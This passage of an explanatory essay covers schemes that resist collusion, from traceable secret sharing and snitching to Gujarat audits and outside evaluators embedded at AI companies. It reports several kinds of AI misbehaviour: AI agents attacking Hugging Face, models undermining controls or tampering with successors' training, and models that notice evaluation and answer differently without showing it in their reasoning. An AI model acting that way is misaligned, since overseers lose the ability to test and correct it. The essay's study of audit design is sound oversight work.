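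Alice can't change the share Bob submitted, but the mask is shared among all the servers, so she can set it to whatever she wants to ask about by making up new shares for the others. Each run of Trudy's software gives her a hint about one combination. The hints are sometimes wrong, but a standard decoding method can recover the string from enough of them. To identify suspects, she changes the servers' shares one server at a time and watches for a change in the software's behaviour.

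Alice cannot frame an honest server, even if she conspires with all the others. But Alice needs Trudy's software and the shares Trudy collected, so she has to catch Trudy, buy them from her, or have arranged the advertisement herself.

*Traceable Secret Sharing* (2024), by the same three cryptographers who warned of risk-free profits, redefined the problem. As Hoffmann describes it in *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem*, the sellers put their shares into a "reconstruction box", which outputs the secret once a buyer adds enough other shares. The tracer has to run the box but doesn't have to look inside it. Hoffmann credits the 2024 paper with the first practical constructions. In the 2021 scheme, the size of a share grows with the square of the secret's size.

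Farràs and Guiot (2025) extended the tracing to groups in which some parties count for more than others. In *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes*, Farràs and Guiot (2026) proved an impossibility result for boxes that remember earlier queries. The tracing methods send a box many related queries, and a box with memory could detect the pattern and stop responding.

Tracing covers only groups too small to rebuild the secret themselves. A larger group can escape more simply by skipping the box, rebuilding the secret and selling that, since the secret is the same whoever sells it. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026) has the same restriction for shares stored in quantum systems. In the sugar beet auction, where two servers were enough to read everything, tracing would have covered only a single server selling its own share.

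The colluders can also enter their shares into a secure multiparty computation that outputs only the secret, so no one, including the buyer, ever sees a share. Goyal and colleagues left this attack to future work.

### Giving one colluder proof against the others

*Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) addresses the joint computation directly. It relies on the fact that one computer can calculate millions of hashes quickly, while a group whose members distrust one another and must calculate each hash jointly is far slower. If rebuilding the secret takes enough hashes, somebody has to do the work on their own machine and ends up with evidence.

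In the version where all holders are needed, the sharing works roughly like this:

1. Each holder picks a long secret number, and the dealer, who owns the secret, picks a short one.
2. Together they calculate a hash of all these numbers, without revealing them, and give the hash to a judge.
3. The dealer encrypts the secret with a key that depends on the short number.

To read the secret, the holders combine their long numbers, and one of them tries every possible short number until the hash matches. That holder now has both the combined number and the short one. If even one holder had kept its number private, nobody could have known the combination, so the pair proves that they pooled their numbers. The judge can check this proof with a single hash. For the same reason, the dealer can't frame an honest holder.

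With only one such puzzle, the colluders might find the short number by luck in a joint computation, so the scheme uses many. Suppose they can calculate about a million hashes jointly in the time available. The formula could then call for 80 puzzles with 262,144 possible short numbers each. Solving them takes about 10 million hashes on average, which is easy for one computer but ten times what the colluders can calculate jointly. The scheme's security depends on joint computation staying slow, much as a delay function depends on the attacker not having a much faster machine.

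The judge can be a program on a public network like Ethereum that takes a deposit from each holder and confiscates it when it receives a valid proof. The proof is useful only before the agreed opening time, because an honest reconstruction afterwards produces the same numbers. This arrangement suits sealed bids or documents under embargo.

Snitching makes collusion harder only when independent parties control the shares. It can't help when one adversary controls enough shares to rebuild the secret. Dziembowski and colleagues exclude this case because such an adversary has no accomplice who could betray it. The Ronin attacker, with five of nine signatures, was in this position.

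### Paying for silence

Only someone who took part in the collusion can obtain a proof, so an honest holder never has one to submit. The scheme therefore relies on colluders who would rather collect a reward than keep quiet, and the other colluders can prepare for being reported.

Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Omertà*, call this smart collusion. Before pooling anything, the colluders each put a deposit into a contract they share, which destroys the deposit of anyone who informs on them. Anonymous reporting doesn't solve the problem, because the contract can destroy every deposit as soon as anyone reports. Kelkar and colleagues prove that for any reward and penalty the designer chooses, a large enough deposit keeps the colluders quiet.

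The designer can at least raise the amount of money colluders must put up to keep each other silent. If it takes five holders to rebuild the secret and each has given the judge a $10,000 deposit, the mechanism withstands retaliation deposits of up to about $40,000 per colluder. In general, if it takes k holders to rebuild the secret, the colluders have to put up about k − 1 times as much as the honest system does, and no design can do better. This favours large groups, although colluders who all stay silent can get their money back.

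Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) designed a stronger cryptographic scheme that still produces a proof when the colluders get help from a trusted third party, such as a contract of this kind. Honest holders also no longer have to do the joint hashing. But according to Kelkar and colleagues, the work covers only one retaliation strategy, and a proof is useless if its owner would lose more by submitting it than by withholding it.

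They see the same weakness in tracing and other methods of accountability. Most of these methods assume that somebody trustworthy will run the procedure and report the result, but if that person also responds to incentives, the colluders can offer them a share of the profits.

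## 2025–2026: who appoints, pays and can silence an AI company's auditors

The company being audited often decides whether to rehire its auditors, so they may do better by keeping quiet, like colluders who hold evidence against each other. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires its most polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. Each factory normally picks its own auditor and pays the fee. The auditor measures the factory's emissions and reports them to the state regulator, which can penalise or shut down factories that exceed the limits. Auditors who report a violation risk losing a client, and inventing an acceptable reading also saves them the cost of measuring.

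Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They followed 473 factories for two years and randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules:

1. The regulator assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
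4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as dust and soot. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. Auditors who worked for factories in both groups were more truthful about those under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

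The factories also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop relative to the variation between factories. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk from the regulator.

Every factory under the new rules got random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, so the experiment can't show what any one of them would have achieved alone. They probably depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, an auditor with a guaranteed fee could stay at home and make up the numbers, and an honest auditor could still lose the client if repeat measurements were added but hiring stayed the same. The bonus for accuracy started a year later, which gives a hint about its effect, but other things may also have changed between the two years.

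### Six evaluators at Anthropic

AI companies still choose their own auditors, whom they usually call evaluators. Until recently, most evaluators only tested finished models shortly before release. That began to change in September 2026, after news that OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that evaluators work inside AI companies and have about as much access as the companies' own risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access".

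Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement on 15 October, with METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees got company equipment and workspace. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but it can't veto their reports, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also notes. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

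The terms had previously been much stricter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was METR's assessment of the company's internal account of its risks. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto all of it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed only minor wording and some details of method at its suggestion. But when a company does veto a review, the public doesn't see the veto, and the company has learned the findings while keeping them from everybody else. Cryptographers call this a breach of fairness.

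In November, METR published its first major assessment with the deeper access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In its place, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

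A right to redact that sounds narrow can still let a company remove most of the evidence if nearly everything of interest is confidential. But it didn't stop METR from publishing an unwelcome conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

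The same investigation showed why access to private documents matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate, but only someone who had seen the private report could tell how close the estimate was to two.

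### Four agreements with OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators on 16 November, each with a separate task. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It can set its own priorities within that run, and plans to test the company's monitoring systems later. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour like deception and manipulation.

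Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks more like contract work than an outside assessment.

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may redact evidence behind a conclusion but can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. The terms are stricter for what Apollo learns from conversations with employees, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

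If an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs or if OpenAI confirms it. Otherwise it can only report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but gives it a say over the kind of information that outsiders are least likely to find themselves.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models, even if it finds that one of them deceives its users. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, including any such findings.

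| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six staff | Less than METR's | Saved versions and records of one training run | A handful of models, and selected internal tests and records |
| Payment | None, apart from free use of models | Anthropic pays | None, apart from free use of models | None; OpenAI covers computing costs |
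| Scope | Risk assessments | Attacks on new models, and tests of their alignment and safeguards | Misbehaviour that OpenAI may have missed | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions | More limited than METR's | Redactions and possible delay | Redactions and possible delay; nothing on internal-only models |
| Duration | Ongoing | Investment planned over five years | One training run at first | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended in 2027 |

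OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team before the pilot starts, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce's published terms don't cover removing a member later. If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. It can also publish which access requests OpenAI declined.

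These arrangements are voluntary, so a company can get rid of an evaluator it dislikes by not inviting it back, which a bank can't do with a government examiner. The law professor Julie Andersen Hill adds that bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity or replace its managers, and in extreme cases can close it (凤凰网, *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI*, 2026, a Chinese account of a CNBC report). AI evaluators can only investigate and report. Hill thinks they resemble an internal compliance department if the companies choose them, control what they see and can ignore them. She concedes that bank supervision has its own failures, including supervisors who grew too close to the banks.

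In Gujarat, the factories that cleaned up most were those with the most reason to fear the regulator. Truthful reports may therefore have less effect on an AI company that nobody can penalise, although bad publicity can also harm it.

### Confidentiality

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as its computing power or training methods. Letting a few evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions is meant as a compromise between full disclosure and asking the public to trust the company.

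This argument is strongest for an investigation like METR's in November. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A detailed account of how one company doubled the speed of its research might well help its competitors do the same, and anyone worried about how fast AI is advancing should want to avoid that. The argument is weaker for something like a record of how often a monitoring system failed, which would embarrass the company more than it would help a competitor.

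The company decides what to redact, at least at first. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei ruled out redacting a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, is wary and expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks that a company that reserves the right to redact has already failed on safety.

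*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a more detailed case for publication. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Companies find it hard to share information privately with competitors, for legal and social reasons, so they learn about each other's safety methods mostly from public documents, which usually leave out the practical details. Publication also lets scientists outside the industry help set standards. A disaster would harm these scientists, but they have less to gain than company employees from moving fast.

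Her third reason applies directly to captured auditors. If evaluators publish only an overall verdict, nobody can tell whether they investigated well. Publishing their evidence and methods lets other scientists judge their work, which makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly evaluators.

This is the closest that AI audits come to Gujarat's repeat measurements, but it's a much weaker check. The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same factory chimney again. A reader of METR's report can disagree with its reasoning but can't repeat the investigation. Because most of the key evidence is redacted, the reader may not be able to judge the reasoning either. METR has the right to disclose a redaction, so it can at least warn readers that something important is missing.

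Evaluators also restrict themselves. METR (2026) tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on AI companies. Companies would be reluctant to give evaluators access without such a rule, but it means that the people who know most about a company's safety practices can say little about them outside an agreed report.

### The case for deeper access

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model misses some of the worst risks. A model may cause harm inside the company long before its release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and an evaluator can't check these with access to only the finished model.

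Models can also often detect when they are being tested, which makes auditing harder. According to Krywko, Transluce found that models tend to answer more cautiously when they identify the user as an employee of an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator who sees only a model's output could easily miss them, because newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have identified the user, as older ones sometimes did.

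By this reasoning, the ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limitation, because it covers the period when Apollo says some of the most severe risks arise.

Evaluators also need to talk to employees. Chiodo says that without employees to explain them, a million documents are no more use to an auditor than none. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which may discourage employees who have complaints about the company.

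OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to talk to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also noted that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz considers the four evaluators credible and the work valuable, especially since nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but thinks the agreements fall short of what Altman promised in September.

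Chiodo wants auditors to have more contact with employees, but also warns that those who get a desk and a badge and go to the Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Changing who pays the auditors wouldn't solve this. Rotating the auditors might, but each new team would have to learn how the company works from the beginning.

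### Who pays

Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, has the clearest conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund the evaluation work directly. Accenture also has Anthropic's largest deployment of Claude Code, a tool that writes software, so the two companies have other business to protect.

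Anthropic says independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. It acknowledges that a pooled fund or a government should pay them, and says it is paying them directly because neither option exists yet. A pooled fund would resemble the one in Gujarat, but if Anthropic still chose the evaluator, it would keep much of its influence.

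Transluce accepts no payment for its OpenAI pilot. METR relies on donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use large amounts of free computing from the companies, provided as access to their models, for its evaluations and research. This access is worth a lot of money. Evaluators that rely on the same AI model may also miss the same faults.

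### Shared staff and donors

Some critics still question the independence of evaluators that refuse company money, because of where their staff and their donors' money come from. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has made AI risk one of its main causes. Evaluators also have links with each other. For example, a METR board member who was formerly its chief operating officer was also a founding adviser to Transluce.

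Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity with ties to both paid for the inspections. Bak-Coleman applies the test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Companies and safety officials also told Curi that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to evaluating those companies' models.

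An evaluator who has never trained a large model may not know where to look, but one who has trained one probably has former colleagues at the company. Shared donors don't show that an evaluator is captured. They may even bias it against the company, since donors who worry about AI risk might prefer alarming findings to reassuring ones. Gujarat's auditors were caught because somebody else measured the emissions. Nobody has measured bias among AI evaluators in a comparable way, so the argument is about their circumstances instead of their accuracy.

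### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has tried to define acceptable conditions for an evaluation in a standard called AEF-1. The standard includes a checklist and requires that the AI company didn't exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly disclosed any potential conflicts of interest. Transluce has promised to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

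*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the standard for gaps. One question on its checklist is whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the company or its direct competitors. Somebody who left the company last month, or who is negotiating for a job there, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

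METR's November assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still no. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own list of disclosures for this, so METR revealed more than the checklist required. In another case, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI helped with a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't include the former job.

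AEF-1 also restricts competitors less. It bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but a rival could do so without breaking that rule, as long as the evaluator disclosed any equity the rival held. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which took investment from Anthropic in 2025 and now assesses OpenAI. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. So Goodfire may have had financial reasons to please both companies.

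Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard is too lenient about relatives, friends and colleagues, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Asking for more disclosure, as medical journals do, would easily close most of these gaps. OpenAI's protocols for its four evaluators already include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

The remaining objection is harder to deal with. A company can influence an evaluation because the evaluator hopes to be invited back, and no disclosure form can remove that hope. METR is unusually frank about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It writes that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected the project's design, for instance by letting companies withdraw silently. It also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. Some interesting details that supported its main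 claims were removed from the report without an explicit note to readers.

Gujarat dealt with this problem by assigning auditors at random, so that an auditor couldn't lose the next job by reporting honestly. An AI version would need a list of qualified evaluators and somebody other than the company to choose from it. Few organisations can do the work, and many of them are linked by staff or donors, so the choice might often be between evaluators who already know each other.

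## How many captured auditors or laboratories a panel can survive

Suppose somebody other than the company chooses five auditors from such a list. One or two of them may still be captured, so the panel needs a rule for reaching a verdict that works even then. Some results about secure computation apply directly to the panel, because they depend only on counting. Others apply only by analogy, because an audit report isn't a value that every honest party would compute in the same way.

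### Fabricating an alarm and suppressing one

Suppose the panel raises an alarm about a model when at least k of its n auditors vote for one. Colluders who want a false alarm need k votes, so k of them can fabricate it by themselves. Colluders who want to suppress a real alarm have to leave fewer than k honest auditors, which takes n − k + 1 of them. For five auditors:

| Votes needed for an alarm (k) | Captured auditors who can fabricate one | Captured auditors who can suppress one | Captured auditors the panel survives, whichever they want |
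|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The second and third columns always add up to 6, so any change to k that makes one attack harder makes the other easier. The same arithmetic applies to reading and blocking in Shamir's scheme. It applies literally to auditors and requires no cryptography, only the assumption that honest auditors vote for an alarm if and only if there is a fault.

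The same table applies to rules for approving models, but with the rows in reverse order. If a model needs approval from four of the five auditors, any two can stop it, which is the same as an alarm with k = 2. So a rule that "four out of five must agree" is harder for a company to corrupt when the four must agree that the model is safe than when they must agree that it is dangerous.

An audited company usually wants its auditors to stay silent, and with k = 1 it would have to capture all five. But a single captured auditor could then raise a false alarm, which a competitor or an investor who has bet against the company might want. With k = 2, the panel survives three auditors who work for the company or one who works for a competitor. That may be a sensible choice if the company has far more opportunities to influence auditors than anyone else does.

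The table also assumes that the company can't change the size of the panel. Suppose k is 3 and one auditor is captured. If the company drops two honest auditors and nobody replaces them, an alarm needs all three remaining votes, so the captured auditor can suppress it alone. On the original panel of five, suppressing it would have taken three captured auditors.

### Publication

Suppose the company reads every report first and can withhold any of them. If five honest auditors all find that a model is dangerous, the company can stop all five reports. Adding more auditors doesn't help, because the company can withhold their reports too.

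The company then has the adversary's power under security with abort. If we count the public as an honest party waiting for the result, this breaches fairness in the technical sense. But the breach doesn't follow from Cleve's theorem, because the company's power comes from a contract and a different contract could remove it. Anthropic's agreement with METR, which includes no veto, shows that a company may accept such a contract.

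If each auditor may publish alone, one honest auditor is enough for disclosure, even if the other four are captured. However, the honest auditor must have had enough access to find the problem. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) adds that access doesn't by itself make an evaluation useful. If five auditors each examine a different fifth of the company's records, only one auditor could find each fault, and the company can hide it by capturing that auditor. OpenAI's four evaluators have largely separate tasks, so for many faults they may be closer to four panels of one than to a panel of four.

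If each auditor can publish alone, any of the five can also reveal the company's legitimate secrets. Under the rule that t + s must be less than n, one compromise is to require three signatures for publication. The panel can then publish even if two auditors stay silent, while two careless auditors are too few to reveal the secrets.

The analogy with secret sharing is weaker here than it looks. Any group of fewer than k holders learns nothing about the secret, but an auditor who has read a training record knows what it says, however many signatures publication requires. An honest auditor will obey the rule and keep quiet, while a dishonest one can send the record to a competitor anonymously. Requiring several signatures therefore prevents more honest disclosure and fewer leaks than we would expect from the arithmetic.

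A panel could use different thresholds for different actions. Any one auditor might be allowed to publish its evidence, while forcing the company to pause a training run might take three votes. A false report can do damage, but the other auditors can answer it in public, and they can't respond to a report that is never published.

If the company insists on reading reports first, auditors can at least make suppression visible by publishing a commitment to each report's text when they deliver it, assuming their contracts allow this. If no report follows, everybody knows that one exists. If the company publishes an altered version, the commitment won't match it. Committing to each section separately would let readers check the parts that the company hasn't redacted. Commitments don't restore fairness, but like identifiable abort, they show who is responsible.

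### Drawing a training run at random

Cleve's theorem applies most directly to choosing what to inspect. Suppose a company has done ten training runs, one of which broke its safety rules, and an auditor has time to examine only one. They number the runs 0 to 9, and the auditor and the company each seal a random digit. The auditor opens its digit first, then the company does, and the last digit of the sum selects the run. If both follow the protocol, the bad run has a 1 in 10 chance of being selected.

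But the company knows the result before it reveals its digit. If the result is the bad run, it can report a technical problem and ask for another draw. Even if the rules allow this only once, the auditor inspects the bad run only if it comes up twice in a row, which has a probability of 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100.

If one run in ten is bad, a year of monthly inspections has a 72% chance of catching at least one bad run when the draws are honest. If the company can force one redraw each month, the chance falls to 11%.

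A perfectly fair draw would also give the company and the auditor a fair coin, since they could call odd numbers heads and even numbers tails. Cleve's theorem therefore rules out such a draw between two parties who take turns sending messages and must end with a result. But the chance of inspection need not fall to 1/100. Suppose they use a protocol like Moran and colleagues', with a secret round among 100, and the auditor uses the last digit it received if the company quits. A company that quits the first time it sees the bad run's number then reduces the chance of inspection only from 10% to 9.1%.

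Many audits can avoid the problem by letting the auditor choose what to inspect. The company then has no message to withhold and nothing to gain from quitting before the choice. A joint draw is useful only if the company fears that the auditor will single out its most valuable secrets, or if the public fears that a captured auditor will pick a clean run.

A panel of five auditors can also make the draw without the company. With a broadcast channel and an honest-majority protocol, the draw is fair as long as no more than two auditors are captured. If the company joins as a sixth party, the protocol still tolerates only two corrupted parties. The company counts as one of them, so the panel can survive only one captured auditor.

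### Refusals, delays and satellites

If the company takes part, the simplest remedy is to treat a refusal as a failed inspection. The company then can't lower its one-in-ten chance of failing by quitting. The rule that whoever hangs up loses works here because everybody knows which result the company wants to avoid.

The penalty for refusing must be at least as large as the penalty for being caught. If an exposed violation would cost the company $50 million and a recorded refusal only $5 million, it will refuse. The rule also punishes honest companies for technical faults. If one draw in 50 breaks down by accident, an honest company inspected monthly will fail about once every four years.

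A delay function doesn't need a penalty during the draw, because the company can't find out whether it wants to quit until it is too late. Owning a hundred thousand AI chips wouldn't let it find out sooner, but a company that designs its own hardware might be able to build one unusually fast machine, and the auditor would have to allow for that.

The third option is to take the random number from an outside source. The company and the auditor agree today to use the last digit of a number that the source will publish at noon tomorrow. Bonneau and colleagues mention two such sources, run by NIST and random.org. They also describe Michael Rabin's 1983 proposal for a satellite that would broadcast signed random numbers to Earth. The startup Cryptosat launched a satellite for this purpose in 2022.

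Using an outside source reintroduces a trusted party, but one with a very limited job. It doesn't see any of the company's data and needn't know that the audit exists. For a monthly inspection, this seems more practical than a delay function, unless the company can influence the source.

All three remedies protect only the draw. The company still has to hand over the selected run's records afterward, so refusal must count as a failure under any of these schemes. The company must also commit to the records of all ten runs before the draw, or it could alter those of the selected run before the auditor arrives.

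*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes chips that could make these commitments automatically. Each chip would take snapshots of its memory at random times and store a hash of each snapshot in secure hardware. During the audit, the company would have to produce snapshots that match the hashes, along with code and data that explain how the computation got from one snapshot to the next. Checking this could take skilled engineers a lot of time and would expose sensitive information to them. The company could keep the logs and hand them over only after an incident, or regulators could receive them after a delay.

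Even a perfect draw can't select a run that isn't on the list. If the company did an eleventh run on unmonitored chips, the auditor has no chance of inspecting it.

### Two laboratories testing each other

Competitors might make better auditors than consultants who hope for more work, because competitors know how to train large models and have no commercial reason to flatter one another. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, after both had relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests (OpenAI, 2025).

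OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following the right instructions when a user's request conflicted with the system's rules. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models tested seemed seriously misaligned, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse.

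We can treat this as a two-party exchange in which each company holds findings about the other. The earlier argument about exchanging signatures on a contract also applies to exchanging two finished reports by message, so at some point one side can have the other's report without having sent its own. OpenAI and Anthropic removed most of the advantage of going second by publishing simultaneously, but each had to rely on the other to do so.

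The contract analogy doesn't match the companies' incentives, though. A company that withholds its findings about a competitor mostly helps that competitor. The greater danger is that both companies agree to stay silent or to play down each other's faults. Then every party is corrupted, and no protocol between the two can protect the public.

Each model in the exercise had a panel of one auditor. OpenAI alone could have suppressed a finding about Claude or fabricated one. Fabrication would have been risky, because the models were public and other researchers could have run similar tests. A false accusation about an unreleased model would be much harder to disprove, because other researchers couldn't test it.

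Even honest tests can favour one side. OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions, partly because each company knew its own models better. In one test, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that people had found by attacking particular OpenAI models. Claude did well, but it may have had weaknesses that those prompts didn't target.

Each company also needed the other's permission to continue. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that Anthropic later cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had broken a rule against using Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said that this had nothing to do with the joint tests, and Anthropic safety researcher Nicholas Carlini said he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. A company that can cancel its tester's account can abort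 the test.

A binding contract could limit that power. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that the companies had come close to one. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the report, says that the draft covered commercial models but not unreleased ones, and that both companies promised not to keep each other's data. Ehsan (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies dropped the deal after it reached the contracts stage, and sees this as a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. That seems too strong, since the 2025 tests were voluntary and did take place, but voluntary tests happen only when both companies want them.

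### Adding a third laboratory

In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Lehane saw no need for an exemption from competition law. Two senators have nevertheless proposed a narrow one, which would let AI companies share information about dangers such as loss of control and biological threats. The three companies also plan to create a standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They hope to launch it by early 2027.

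If three companies audited each other, two would judge the third. Either judge could fabricate an alarm if raising it took one vote, or suppress it if raising it took both. Depending on the rule, the group could withstand one judge who suppresses alarms or one who fabricates them, but it would need more members to withstand either kind.

The extra members would also have to come from outside the industry. All three companies may want to reassure the public, and a coalition of all three would include the whole panel, so no choice of k could protect against it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists conditions that make collusion easier, such as a small group whose members deal with each other repeatedly, high stakes and barriers to entry. Leading AI companies meet all of them. This doesn't show that they collude, but it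 is a reason not to count them as three independent auditors.

### Chips that count signatures

Thresholds apply most literally where a machine enforces them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting AI chips in tamper-proof enclosures with a second processor that can check what the chips do. This processor could enforce rules, such as a limit on the computing used to train one model. The power to change these rules could belong to the chip's owner or, at the other extreme, to a quorum of states.

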